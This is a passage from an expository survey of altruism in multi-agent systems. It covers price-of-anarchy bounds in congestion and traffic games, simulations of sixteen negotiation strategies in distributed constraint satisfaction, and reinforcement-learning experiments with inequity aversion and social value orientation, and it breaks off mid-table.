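The same problem occurs with larger groups. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) analyses agents that each choose one of several identical machines, where the delay on a machine equals the number of agents using it. With ten agents and ten machines, the best arrangement is one agent per machine, which gives a total delay of 10 across all agents. If every agent picks a machine at random, the expected total is 19. The paper proves that random choice remains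 an equilibrium at every altruism weight, because no agent can lower the expected total by favouring one machine when the others choose at random.

### The worst and the best equilibrium

Choosing among machines is a congestion game. Each agent picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route or the machines for a task, and each resource becomes slower as more agents use it. A congestion game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay.

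For congestion games with linear delays and agents that all have the same weight α, Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

*Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) extends this bound to a wider range of equilibria and shows that some games reach it exactly. The bound rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for full altruists, so the worst equilibrium can be worse when agents are more altruistic. But the guarantee for the best equilibrium improves with altruism. The price of stability is at most 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 when agents are selfish (α = 0) to 1 when they are fully altruistic (α = 1).

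Chen and colleagues give an example, with three agents and α at 1, in which altruism can trap a group in a worse outcome. The agents use three heavy machines, on which the delay is two minutes per user, and three light machines, on which it is one minute per user. Each agent can follow a short plan, which needs one heavy and one light machine, or a long plan, which needs two heavy machines and one light one. If all three follow their short plans, nobody shares a machine, so each agent's delay is 3 minutes and the total is 9. If all three follow their long plans, every heavy machine has two users, so each agent's delay is 9 minutes and the total is 27.

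Suppose all three agents are following their long plans and one considers switching to its short plan. The short plan uses a heavy machine that already has two users and a light machine that already has one, so the agent's delay would be 8 minutes. This saves it a minute, so a selfish agent switches. The second agent can then cut its delay from 9 minutes to 5 by switching, and the third from 10 to 3. The group therefore reaches the best arrangement in three selfish moves.

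A full altruist in the first agent's position also counts the effect on the others. Switching would save it a minute, delay one of the others by a minute and leave the third agent no better or worse off, so the total would stay at 27. It has no reason to switch, and neither do the others. An agent with α = 0.9 would switch, because it values its own minute slightly more than somebody else's.

Chen and colleagues explain the general pattern in the same way. An agent that changes its choice may affect many others. A selfish agent ignores these effects, while an altruist may decide against the change because of them. Altruists can therefore stay in more arrangements, including some very good and some very bad ones that selfish agents would leave. An altruist of this kind also considers only its own next move, not whether a move that gains nothing now would let the others make better ones.

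The table gives bounds for several kinds of game. In each row, all agents have the same weight.

| Kind of game | Equilibrium | Bound | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear delays | Worst | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Congestion, linear delays | Best | 2/(1 + α) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, four agents | Worst | 4/(1 − α) | 4 | 8 | No limit |
| Cost sharing, four agents | Best | 2.08(1 − α) + α | 2.08 | 1.54 | 1 |
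| Utility games | Worst | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One machine per agent, linear delays | Worst without random choice | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Continuous traffic, linear delays | Worst | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |

Altruism does the most damage in cost-sharing games, where the users of a facility split a fixed price. Suppose four agents with α at ½ share a server that costs 8, although a server that costs 1 would serve them equally well. Each pays 2. An agent that moved to the cheap server alone would save 1, but the other three would pay 2 more between them, raising the total from 8 to 9. At half weight, the harm to the others exactly cancels the saving, and the agent stays. A full altruist would refuse to be the first to leave however expensive the old server was, even though all four would benefit from leaving together.

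In a utility game, agents choose resources to produce value for the group, and some value is lost when their choices overlap. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst equilibrium can have half the best possible value at any level of altruism. For example, agent A can watch either of two sites, and agent B can watch the first site or do nothing. The group gets a point for each site that somebody watches. If A watches the first site and B does nothing, the group gets one point. A switching sites or B joining A would leave the total at one, so even a fully altruistic agent has no reason to change its choice alone. To get two points, A must move to the second site and B must watch the first.

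More altruism does improve the worst case when each agent needs only one machine and doesn't choose it at random. An agent that switches then affects only the users of the machine it leaves and the one it joins. If some agents are full altruists and the rest are selfish, the worst-case bound still falls as the share of altruists grows. But the guarantee doesn't hold when agents choose at random. Ten agents that pick at random among ten identical machines have nearly twice the necessary delay, however much weight they give to others.

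Altruism also improves the worst case in traffic where each driver is a negligible part of the whole. A driver's effect on total delay is then tiny, so theorists define an altruist by the rate at which total delay would grow if more drivers made the same choice. On a road where *x* is the share of traffic and *d*(*x*) is the delay, the driver minimises

*d*(*x*) + α*x* × (the rate at which *d* rises with *x*)

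Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone's journey takes an hour. Full altruists also count the delay they cause others, so they treat the second road as taking 2*x* hours. Half of them take each road, and the average journey falls to 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

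### Altruists among selfish drivers

Those results for continuous traffic assume that every driver has the same weight, but considerate self-driving cars will share the road with selfish human drivers. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020), Brown uses the perversity index to measure how much harm full altruists can do in such a mixture. The index is the highest possible ratio of total delay in the mixed population to total delay if everyone were selfish, so a value of 1 means that altruists never increase total delay.

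Brown considers series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. If the selfish share of traffic is *s* and delays are polynomials of degree *p* (1 for linear delays), the index is

1 + *p* × (the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*)

The harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. The mixture can then have 1.5 times the total delay of an entirely selfish population if delays are linear, and three times if they are of degree 4. The price of anarchy for selfish drivers is lower in both cases, at 4/3 and about 2.15.

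This can happen with only three roads. In the linear case, a detour always takes 2 hours, a side road always takes 1 hour, and a main road takes 2*x* hours if a share *x* of the traffic uses it. Half the vehicles can use all three roads, and the rest can use only the detour and the main road.

If all the drivers are selfish, those without access to the side road take the main road, and the rest take the side road. The main road carries half the traffic and takes an hour, so everyone's journey takes an hour.

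Now suppose that the vehicles without access to the side road are full altruists and the rest are still selfish. In the worst equilibrium, the selfish drivers all take the main road and leave the side road empty. The main road takes them an hour, no longer than the side road would, so they have no reason to switch. An altruist counts joining them as 2 hours, one for its own journey and one for the delay it would add to the others' journeys. The detour also takes 2 hours and delays nobody, so the altruists take it. The average journey rises to 1.5 hours.

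| | Detour | Main road | Side road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Nobody | Half the traffic, 1 hour | Half the traffic, 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Half altruistic | Altruists, 2 hours | Selfish drivers, 1 hour | Nobody | 1.5 hours |

Both groups are indifferent between two roads in this equilibrium, and the same network also has an equilibrium with an average of 1 hour. But the harm doesn't depend on these ties. If the detour takes 1.99 hours and the side road 1.01, the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. The average is then 1.495 hours, which is 48 percent more than the 1.01 hours if everyone is selfish.

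The altruists could have prevented the harm by committing to the main road instead of giving way. With half the traffic already on it, the main road would have been no faster than the side road, and slower if the selfish drivers joined. The selfish drivers would therefore have taken the side road, and the average travel time would have been an hour. The altruists go wrong because each takes the selfish drivers' routes as fixed. Chen and colleagues describe an alternative called a Stackelberg strategy, in which a benevolent authority commits its share of the traffic first and the selfish drivers adapt. Central control alone may not be enough. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) proves that if delays are convex, a planner who routes all the altruistic vehicles reaches the same equilibrium as vehicles that decide separately.

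A later result appears to contradict Brown's. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) prove that adding full altruists never increases total delay in a series-parallel network under two conditions. Every driver must be able to use every permitted route, and the network must be "Braess-resistant", meaning drivers may combine its stretches of road in any way that leads to the destination.

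Brown's three roads are a series-parallel network and meet the second condition. They fail the first, because the altruists have no access to the side road. If they could use it, they would take it instead of the detour, and the average would be an hour, the same as for selfish drivers. Altruists would then reduce delay only if they made up more than half the traffic. If they made up three quarters, only the selfish quarter would use the main road, which would take them half an hour, and the average would fall to 52.5 minutes.

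The condition on combining roads matters too. In an example from Hill and Brown, drivers either choose one of two roads in each of two stages or take a bypass around both stages, and one of the four combinations of roads is not allowed. When half the traffic becomes altruistic, the altruists move to the bypass to leave room for others. The selfish drivers then switch to a combination that uses the more crowded road in each stage, and total delay rises from 4 to 5. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road slows everyone down because selfish drivers crowd onto it.

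A designer would therefore need to know which resources the considerate agents can use and how the selfish ones will respond to the space they leave. Without that knowledge, no way of setting the weights is entirely safe. Yi and Wei cite Brown and Marden's proof that any mechanism that ignores the network's layout and lowers total delay on some networks must raise it on others. Hill and Brown have looked for a moderate weight that limits the possible harm while keeping some of the benefit.

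### Worst cases and typical cases

A price of anarchy of 3 describes the worst equilibrium of the worst game in a large family, and the worst game can differ at each weight. It does not mean that altruists usually triple the delay, or that making a particular group more altruistic will increase its delay. *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) compares this approach with one that keeps the game fixed and changes only the weight.

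Even in a fixed game, altruism can create a bad equilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two agents can each use resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. At best, they share resource 2 and each take one of the other two, for a total cost of 15. In a worse arrangement, one agent uses resource 1 and the other uses resources 3 and 4, for a total of 16. The agent on resource 1 could save 1.5 by moving to resources 2 and 3, but this would raise the other agent's cost by 2 and the total by 0.5. By the threshold formula we used for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent stays put if its weight on the other is at least 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 0.75, which keeps the group in the worse arrangement.

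The mistake is small, though. It leads to a total cost of 16 instead of 15, a ratio of about 1.07, which is far below the bound of 3. It is also avoidable, because the best arrangement remains an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1. Agents already in that arrangement would have no reason to leave it if their designer raised the weight they place on others.

Milchtaich also identifies games in which altruism cannot cause this harm. One condition is that agents can get from any arrangement to any other by changing their choices one at a time, with the load on each resource only rising or only falling along the way. If each additional user of a resource also adds at least as much to total cost as the one before, a higher shared weight never increases total cost in equilibrium, and full altruists always reach the best outcome. The same is true of continuous traffic in which all drivers have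 the same weight. More generally, Milchtaich finds that when altruism makes an equilibrium gradually worse, that equilibrium is unstable. Small disturbances can move agents away from it, so they are less likely to remain there.

For mixed traffic, Yi and Wei analyze individual networks instead of the worst case. In some cases, they can determine from a network's layout and delays whether adding full altruists will reduce total delay, increase it or leave it unchanged. They also prove that, for a class of delay functions common in traffic engineering, every equilibrium has the same total delay.

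All these results concern equilibria, and real agents may not reach one. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites experiments with reinforcement learning on the road network from Braess's paradox, where selfish behaviour at equilibrium is as inefficient as it can be with linear delays. While they were still learning, the self-interested agents did much better than they would have at equilibrium. If selfish agents already do better than theory suggests, altruism has less room to improve the outcome. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism tends to help or harm in such systems, which they found unsurprising given how many variables a study would have to control for.

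## Simulations: sixteen negotiation strategies among cooperative agents

Theorists who study equilibria ask where agents end up and mostly leave aside how long they take to get there, but a team that has to act soon may care more about speed. If the three agents on the shared machine all belong to one company and any order of jobs will do, the best way to negotiate is whichever produces a workable schedule first. Jung, Tambe and Kulkarni (2001), in *Argumentation as Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, simulated teams of 512 agents in this position. In most of their tests, agents agreed sooner when each made room only for the neighbours that had to fit around it than when each left all its neighbours as much room as possible, which the researchers had expected to be fastest.

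### Pilots and radar sensors

The study grew out of two applications. In one, software pilots fly helicopters in a simulated battle. Each pilot needs a firing position that lets it hit the enemy while protected from return fire, and two positions conflict if they are within a kilometre of each other. A commander plans positions that are far enough apart. But Tambe and Jung (1999) explain in *Towards conflict resolution in agent teams via argumentation* that pilots reacting to unexpected enemy vehicles can still end up too close together.

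Suppose two pilots are 100 metres apart, and each knows of an enemy unit that the other has not seen. The first pilot proposes that both move 450 metres away from each other, which would put them a kilometre apart, and gives the position of the enemy unit it knows about as a reason. The second pilot can move only 300 metres because of the enemy unit it knows about, so it reports that unit and proposes that the first pilot move 600 metres instead. The two pilots can now agree, but the first pilot's longer move may bring it too close to a third pilot, in which case the negotiation continues.

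In the other application, fixed radar sensors track moving targets. Each sensor has three sectors, and its agent can switch on at most one at a time. Tracking a target accurately takes at least three sensors with overlapping sectors, and every sensor has to switch off now and then to save power. An agent that detects a target asks its neighbours to cover the same area and tells them why. A neighbour may refuse because its power is low or it is busy with another target.

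Researchers call the reasons given with such proposals "arguments." Tambe and Jung had built CONSA, a system that lets teammates negotiate with arguments. Some of its rules would be unwise among rivals. For example, a CONSA agent treats what a teammate says about its own role and abilities as strong evidence. An agent that learns a conflict no longer matters must tell the others before leaving the negotiation. Agents can also improve each other's arguments. If one scout reports that the scouting is complete and names the closest enemy unit it saw, a second scout that saw a closer one accepts the report and corrects that detail.

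Arguing takes time, so CONSA agents compare the benefits and drawbacks of an argument before they start one. In simulated football, for example, an opponent may score while two defenders disagree about whether the ball is a threat. The system worked well with a few agents, but with hundreds of pilots or sensors the effort of processing arguments might outweigh the benefit. Jung and colleagues thought that building systems of that size to test this would take too much work, and that the pilots' complexity would make it hard to tell what had caused a success or failure, so they turned the negotiation into an abstract puzzle instead.

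### Negotiation as a puzzle

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In Sudoku, for example, the empty cells are the variables. In a distributed constraint satisfaction problem, several agents each hold part of the problem and have to solve it by exchanging messages. Yeoh and Yokoo (2012), in *Distributed Problem Solving*, place such problems in a field where researchers assume the agents are a team with a common goal.

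The table shows how the parts of a negotiation correspond to the parts of the puzzle, for the pilots and for the shared machine.

| Part of the puzzle | Pilots | Shared machine |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | A pilot's firing position | A job's start time |
| Local constraint, which one agent knows | An enemy unit that only this pilot has seen | A deadline that only this agent knows |
| External constraint, which links agents | Neighbours keep a kilometre apart | Only one job runs at a time |
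| Communicated constraint (an argument) | "The enemy rules out these positions" | "The deadline rules out these hours" |
| Value-ordering heuristic (a strategy) | Which position to propose first | Which start time to propose first |

A value-ordering heuristic is a rule that determines which permitted options an agent tries first. Any order eventually leads to the same solutions, but a good one can lead to a solution much sooner.

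An argument shortens the list of options the receiver has to consider. Suppose that agents choose among five numbered slots, and that neighbours' choices must be at least two slots apart. Agent A can use only slots 1, 2 and 3. Once A tells its neighbour B this, B can rule out slot 2 before A chooses, because slot 2 is too close to every slot open to A. B then sends its shorter list to its other neighbours, who may be able to shorten theirs. This process, called constraint propagation, rarely solves the puzzle alone. The remaining options can still clash, so the agents alternate between shortening their lists and choosing slots.

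Agents send their arguments in the same messages as their choices. Jung and colleagues assumed that communication overhead depends mainly on the number of messages, so they counted no extra overhead for arguments. This is reasonable for a short list of slots, but would be less so if the arguments were long or if an agent had to reveal something its principal wanted to keep private.

### Who has to fit around whom

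The agents also need a rule for which one changes its choice when two choices clash. Jung and colleagues used asynchronous weak-commitment search, which Yokoo developed in *Asynchronous Weak-commitment Search for Solving Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (1995). Each agent has a priority, a whole number that can rise during the negotiation, and has to avoid clashes with neighbours of higher priority.

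When an agent finds that its current choice breaks a constraint, it looks for an option that is compatible with the current choices of all its higher-priority neighbours. Jung and colleagues call it the "good" case if there is at least one such option, and the agent then chooses among those that are compatible. They call it the "nogood" case if there is none. The agent then does three things:

1. It records the combination of choices that blocked it and tells the others, so that they can avoid repeating it.
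2. It raises its priority to one more than the highest priority among its neighbours.
3. It chooses from its whole list, and the neighbours that clash with its choice have to move.

An agent gains priority when it gets stuck, regardless of how important its job is. This prevents one agent's bad choice from forcing lower-priority agents to search exhaustively for a way around it.

In both cases, Yokoo's method uses the min-conflict heuristic, in which the agent takes the option that clashes with the fewest of its neighbours' current choices. In the good case it counts only clashes with lower-priority neighbours, since it has already avoided the others. An agent that follows this rule considers its neighbours' current choices but not their alternatives. If the neighbours have sent arguments, the agent also knows which options they have, and can choose a slot that leaves many of those options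 open.

### Four orderings and sixteen strategies

Jung and colleagues measured this kind of consideration by flexibility, the total number of options an agent's choice leaves open to its neighbours. They obtained three alternatives to the min-conflict heuristic by counting the options of different groups of neighbours.

| Ordering | The agent prefers the option that |
|---|---|
| Basic | clashes with the fewest current choices |
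| High | leaves the most options to its higher-priority neighbours |
| Low | leaves the most options to its lower-priority neighbours |
| All | leaves the most options to all its neighbours together |

An agent uses one of four orderings in the good case and one of the same four in the nogood case, which makes sixteen strategies. In the low-high strategy, for example, an agent uses "low" in the good case and "high" in the nogood case. The baseline, basic-basic, is Yokoo's method with arguments added. Agents can use the three orderings other than basic only if they exchange arguments, because otherwise they would not know their neighbours' options.

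Jung and colleagues define the cooperativeness of a choice as the flexibility it leaves to all the agent's neighbours, so all-all is the most cooperative strategy. The six strategies that use "all" in only one of the two cases rank next, and the other nine, including low-low, rank lowest. But an agent that follows low-low still leaves as much flexibility as it can to the neighbours that have to adapt to its choices, so it is not selfish.

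An agent that adds up its neighbours' options could in principle favour a choice that leaves one neighbour with many options and another with none. Jung and colleagues point out that constraint propagation prevents this, because agents have already removed any option incompatible with everything a neighbour could choose. Each neighbour therefore keeps at least one option compatible with the agent's choice, although the neighbour can still get stuck if a third agent blocks that option.

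### An example with five slots

The same five slots can show how too much consideration for some neighbours might slow a group down. Agents A, B, C and D form a chain in that order, and neighbours again have to be at least two slots apart. A has a higher priority than B, and both B and D have a higher priority than C. A holds slot 1 but could also use 2 or 3. C can use only slots 1 and 5, and it has to leave slot 1 because D has just taken slot 2.

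B needs a new slot and can take 3, 4 or 5 without clashing with A, so this is the good case. The table shows how many options each choice would leave B's neighbours.

| B takes | Options left to A | Options left to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slot 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If B uses "low", it considers only C and takes slot 3. C can then move to slot 5, and nobody has to make another change. If B uses "all", it takes slot 5 because this leaves the most options in total. C's only option compatible with B is now slot 1, which D blocks, so C is stuck. (An agent using "high" would also take slot 5. One using "basic" would choose at random, because none of B's three options clashes with slot 1, which C still holds.)

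C then raises its priority above B's and D's and chooses again. If C takes slot 1, D has to move. If C takes slot 5, B has to move to slot 3, where "low" would have put it originally. The extra options B left A didn't help, because A already had a slot and did not need to move.

B makes this mistake because it knows which slots C could use but not that D is blocking C. If D could have used only slot 2, it would have said so in its argument, C would have removed slot 1 from its list, and B would have learned that C needed slot 5. B would then have avoided the mistake by taking slot 3 under any of the four orderings. In the example, D could also use other slots, so it had no such restriction to report.

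Leaving room for a higher-priority neighbour is sometimes useful. If A later had to move from slot 1 to slot 2, B would have to leave slot 3, but if B were in slot 5, it could stay there. Whether "low" or "all" works better in a large group therefore depends on how often each kind of trouble occurs, which is hard to work out without a simulation.

### Results of the simulations

Jung and colleagues arranged their 512 agents either in a chain, where each agent had two neighbours (fewer at the ends) and twelve values to choose from, or in a grid, where each had four neighbours (fewer at the edges) and 36 values. They also varied the share of agents with a local constraint from none to all. The constraint limited an agent to a randomly placed block of adjacent values, much as A could use only slots 1 to 3.

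They ran 500 tests and measured both the number of cycles, or rounds of negotiation, before the agents reached a solution and the amount of computation. To measure computation, they took the largest number of constraint checks any agent made in each cycle and added these numbers up. Comparing more options before choosing could reduce the number of cycles but require more computation, so the two measures together show whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

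Low-low was the best of the sixteen strategies in nearly all conditions, in both the chain and the grid. All-all did better than low-low in the chain when no agent had a local constraint, and low-high did better than low-low in the grid when 90 percent of agents had one. Jung and Tambe report in their longer paper that even where all-all beat low-low, a less cooperative strategy such as low-high could beat all-all. All-all also needed at least as many cycles as the less cooperative strategies, so the extra computation that "all" requires does not explain its poor result. The difference between all-all and the best strategy was statistically significant at every percentage of agents with local constraints.

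Some consideration for neighbours helped a great deal. In the grid, the baseline needed on average up to four times as many constraint checks and up to seven times as many cycles as the best cooperative strategy. In some individual tests the difference was more than thirtyfold. All-all also needed less computation than the baseline in the grid, and in the chain when many agents had local constraints.

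These comparisons come from graphs of only the hardest tenth of the problems, which Jung and colleagues defined as those where the baseline needed the most cycles. This probably exaggerates the gains over the baseline, since some problems were included only because the baseline had an unlucky run. However, the average over all problems showed a similar pattern, and the selection doesn't obviously favor low-low over all-all.

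In the good case, strategies that used the "high" or "basic" ordering did clearly worse than those that used "low" or "all". Both of the better orderings take account of lower-priority neighbours, which have to fit around whatever the agent chooses. "All" also takes account of higher-priority neighbours, which don't have to adapt to the agent's choice. Consideration for lower-priority neighbours plausibly produced most of the benefit, and counting higher-priority neighbours as well may sometimes have led agents to the wrong option, as it did with B.

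Jung and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Jung and Tambe leave a mathematical account of the differences between strategies to future work. *On Modeling Argumentation as Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, an earlier version of the study by Jung, Tambe and colleagues, offers a partial explanation. The researchers tried "high" in the nogood case because agents with few options tend to have gained a high priority. If a stuck agent leaves room for them when it chooses again, they are less likely to get stuck in the next cycle. The earlier study tested chains, rings, trees and grids, with 100 runs, and low-high was the best strategy in all four layouts except when no agent had a local constraint.

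They also measured how much work the agents did in each cycle. Low-high needed the least work overall but had the highest workload per cycle. They took this to mean that more agents were busy at once and shared the effort more evenly. This helps explain how a strategy can save both cycles and computation, but not why "low" spreads the work better than "all".

The later tests favoured low-low over low-high in most conditions, so the best ordering for a stuck agent seems to depend on details of the puzzle. The advantage of "low" in the good case was more consistent. It appeared in both versions of the study, even though they differed in the number of runs, the size of the grid agents' lists and how local constraints limited an agent's options.

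All the puzzles had several solutions, and the researchers treated them as equally good. The agents therefore never had to decide who would go without, as two principals do when they both need most of a ten-hour day. They also had no reason to look for a better solution once they had found one.

The radar application provides a little evidence about tracking error, a result other than speed. The agents had to switch on the right sectors in time, so slow or poor coordination would increase it. Experts considered an average error of up to 3 units acceptable. In a simulator, Jung and colleagues' first test configurations kept it below 1. With six or eight sensors, unsuitable negotiation strategies led to errors above 3 units, and a cooperative response brought the error below that limit in some cases. These were initial results, and the researchers don't report how each of the sixteen strategies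 performed.

### Looking after the worst-off neighbour

In the longer paper, Jung and Tambe tested a second set of sixteen strategies, in which an agent considers only the neighbour that its choice would leave with the fewest options. This resembles the egalitarian rule for dividing a resource, except that it counts options rather than utility.

The change did not make all-all the best strategy. Low-low was still the fastest in the grid, except when 90 percent of agents had a local constraint. Some cooperative strategies became slower, and all-all even needed more cycles than the baseline when 40 to 70 percent of agents in the grid had a local constraint.

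The five-slot example suggests one reason. Slot 3 leaves A with one option, and slots 4 and 5 each leave C with one. The worst-off neighbour has one option in every case, so an agent that looks only at that neighbour has no reason to prefer any of the three slots. Jung and Tambe's agents used the min-conflict heuristic to break such ties, but that would not have helped B, since none of its options clashed with C's current slot. "Low" still works with the new measure, because C is B's only lower-priority neighbour and slot 3 leaves C with two options.

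### When arguments help

Jung and colleagues ran the baseline with and without arguments to see whether arguments justified the extra processing. They used a chain of only 16 agents because a single run with 512 agents took an hour without arguments. In the earlier version of the study, most 512-agent runs without arguments had exceeded the limit of 10,000 cycles. In the 16-agent chain, arguments reduced both the number of cycles and the amount of computation, so they generally saved agents more time than they took to process.

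The benefit was smallest when none, a tenth or all of the agents had local constraints. If nobody has a local constraint, there is nothing to report. Jung and Tambe explain the other end of the range by counting the combinations of choices that agents might have to search. Suppose there are *n* agents, a share *r* of them has a local constraint, and each constraint divides an agent's list of options by *s*. If arguments spread the restriction to everyone, then

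combinations with arguments / combinations without = 1 / *s*⁽¹⁻ʳ⁾ⁿ

With 16 agents and constraints that halve an agent's list, arguments reduce the number of combinations by a factor of 4,096 if four agents have a constraint, and by a factor of 16 if twelve have one. If all sixteen have one, arguments don't reduce the number at all, because every list is already short.

The formula fits the weak benefit at the top of the range, but it also implies that arguments should help most when very few agents have a constraint. The simulations found little benefit when a tenth of the agents had one. The formula probably fails here because it assumes that a restriction spreads to everyone. In the five-slot puzzle, A's limit to slots 1 to 3 lets B rule out slot 2. But if B's next neighbour can use all five slots, that neighbour cannot rule out any of them from B's shorter list, so A's restriction has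 no effect beyond B. In a chain of 16 agents, a tenth is only one or two agents, and their reports may never affect much of the chain.

The agents in these tests also had no reason to misreport their options, so Jung and colleagues' results apply to teams whose members can believe each other. In a mixed-motive setting, agents would have a reason to misreport. If C could use several slots but preferred slot 5, it could claim it could use only that one. B would then rule out slots 4 and 5, leaving slot 5 free for C. An ordering that gives the most room to the neighbours with the fewest options would reward agents for claiming to have few.

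### No strategy is best everywhere

A sequel, *Enabling Efficient Conflict Resolution in Multiple Spacecraft Missions via DCSP* (Jung, Tambe and colleagues, 2002), applied the same strategies to fleets of spacecraft. Four spacecraft at the corners of a tetrahedron can measure the average electric current through the space between them, which none could do alone. If one spacecraft's earlier observation takes longer than expected, it has to change the start time of the shared measurement, and the others have to change their plans too. The fleet needs to resolve such conflicts before the phenomenon it is meant to measure has passed.

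The researchers now called their measure "local cooperativeness". The new name is more accurate because an agent counts only its immediate neighbours' options and looks only one step ahead. In the five-slot example, B's choice of slot 5 was the most cooperative by this measure, but it left the group worse off than slot 3 would have. The altruists in congestion games can similarly leave the group worse off.

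The new simulations again used 512 agents in a grid, but the local constraints limited agents to randomly selected values instead of a continuous block. All-all was again not the best. Low-low did best when half the agents had a local constraint, and low-high when 90 percent did. In another domain, which the paper does not describe, all-high was better than low-low. An agent using all-high makes room for all its neighbours in the good case, so "low" is not always the better choice in that case. The researchers concluded that no single strategy is best for every problem.

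A designer would then need a way to choose a strategy for each new problem. Testing all sixteen on hundreds of large puzzles takes a lot of computation, so Jung and colleagues built a small model to predict which would do best. It represents one agent in the grid and its four neighbours. Each of the five is in either the good or the nogood case, which makes 32 states, and all five start in the good case. In each cycle, the strategy determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state has a penalty proportional to the number of stuck agents. The model adds up the expected penalties from the start, and the strategy with the lowest total should be the fastest.

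The researchers compared low-low, low-high and high-high in this way, with half and with 90 percent of agents constrained. Both times, the model ranked the three strategies in the same order as the full simulations. This supports the idea that strategies are slow when they cause agents to get stuck, as B's use of "all" did to C. But it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new problem would be, because the researchers had taken the model's probabilities from simulations with 512 agents. The model also doesn't explain why one strategy causes more agents to get stuck than another, because it takes those probabilities as given.

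Jung and Tambe (2004), in *Performance Models for Large Scale Multi-Agent System*, extended the approach by combining several small models to represent a larger group. They report that they could predict the performance of five strategies in four kinds of problem, and again found that no strategy was best in all of them. A team could use such a model to change its strategy as its circumstances change, for example when more of its spacecraft have restrictions of their own. It would still be choosing among orderings that a person had written, whereas a learned agent can develop its own from experience.

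## Training experiments: learned agents compared with hand-written ones

A reinforcement learning agent can learn to help others if its reward depends partly on their results. The simplest method is to reward every agent with the group's total, which amounts to an altruism weight of 1. Researchers have also tried weaker and more complicated mixtures, and the most generous mixture has not always produced the highest group total.

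One reason is that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn from its own actions. Suppose the testing agent does nothing while the reporting and backup agents finish their jobs on the shared machine. The group's total reward still rises, so training may reinforce the testing agent's inactivity. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

### Guilt and envy

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect in a field, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more remain nearby, and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can give up one point to make another agent lose fifty.

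Agents that cared only about their own points did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then added two penalties, which they took from a model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

reward = own points − *e* × (others' average lead) − *g* × (own average lead)

To get the others' average lead, take how far each of them is ahead of the agent, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead, and average these amounts. The agent's own average lead is calculated the same way from how far it is ahead of each of them. The researchers compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. If an agent has 6 points, three others have 2 each and the last has 10, the others' average lead is 1 and the agent's is 3. An envious agent with *e* = 5 would get a reward of 1, and a guilty agent with *g* = 0.05 would get 5.85. Those two values gave the strongest results.

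In Cleanup, guilt worked well. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help, because fining another agent doesn't clean the water. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too many apples, so they learned to take fewer. But the fines were so large that the group lost much of what it had gained.

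Neither penalty was best in both games, and the one that protected the apples in Harvest had nothing to do with generosity. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, since cooperation in Cleanup depended on nearly every agent being guilty. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalties. Stripping an area leaves the group with fewer apples much later, but a penalty for inequality comes at once, so it helps partly by making a distant harm easier to learn from.

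### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. They first calculate the angle that describes how rewards are actually divided:

θ = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

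The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, its social value orientation, and loses reward when the actual angle differs from it:

objective = own reward − *w* × |target angle − θ|

Suppose an agent has collected three apples and the others average one each. The angle is arctan(1/3), or about 18°. If the agent's target is 45°, it misses by about 27° (0.46 radians). With *w* at 0.2, the penalty is 0.09 and the objective is 2.91.

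The angle measures relative shares, not amounts. An agent with a target of 45° receives no penalty whether everyone has three apples or everyone has one. Its target therefore discourages inequality but doesn't directly reward making the group richer.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while the targets in a mixed population varied around a mean. The table shows the average total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents get the same reward and 0 when one agent gets everything.

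| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
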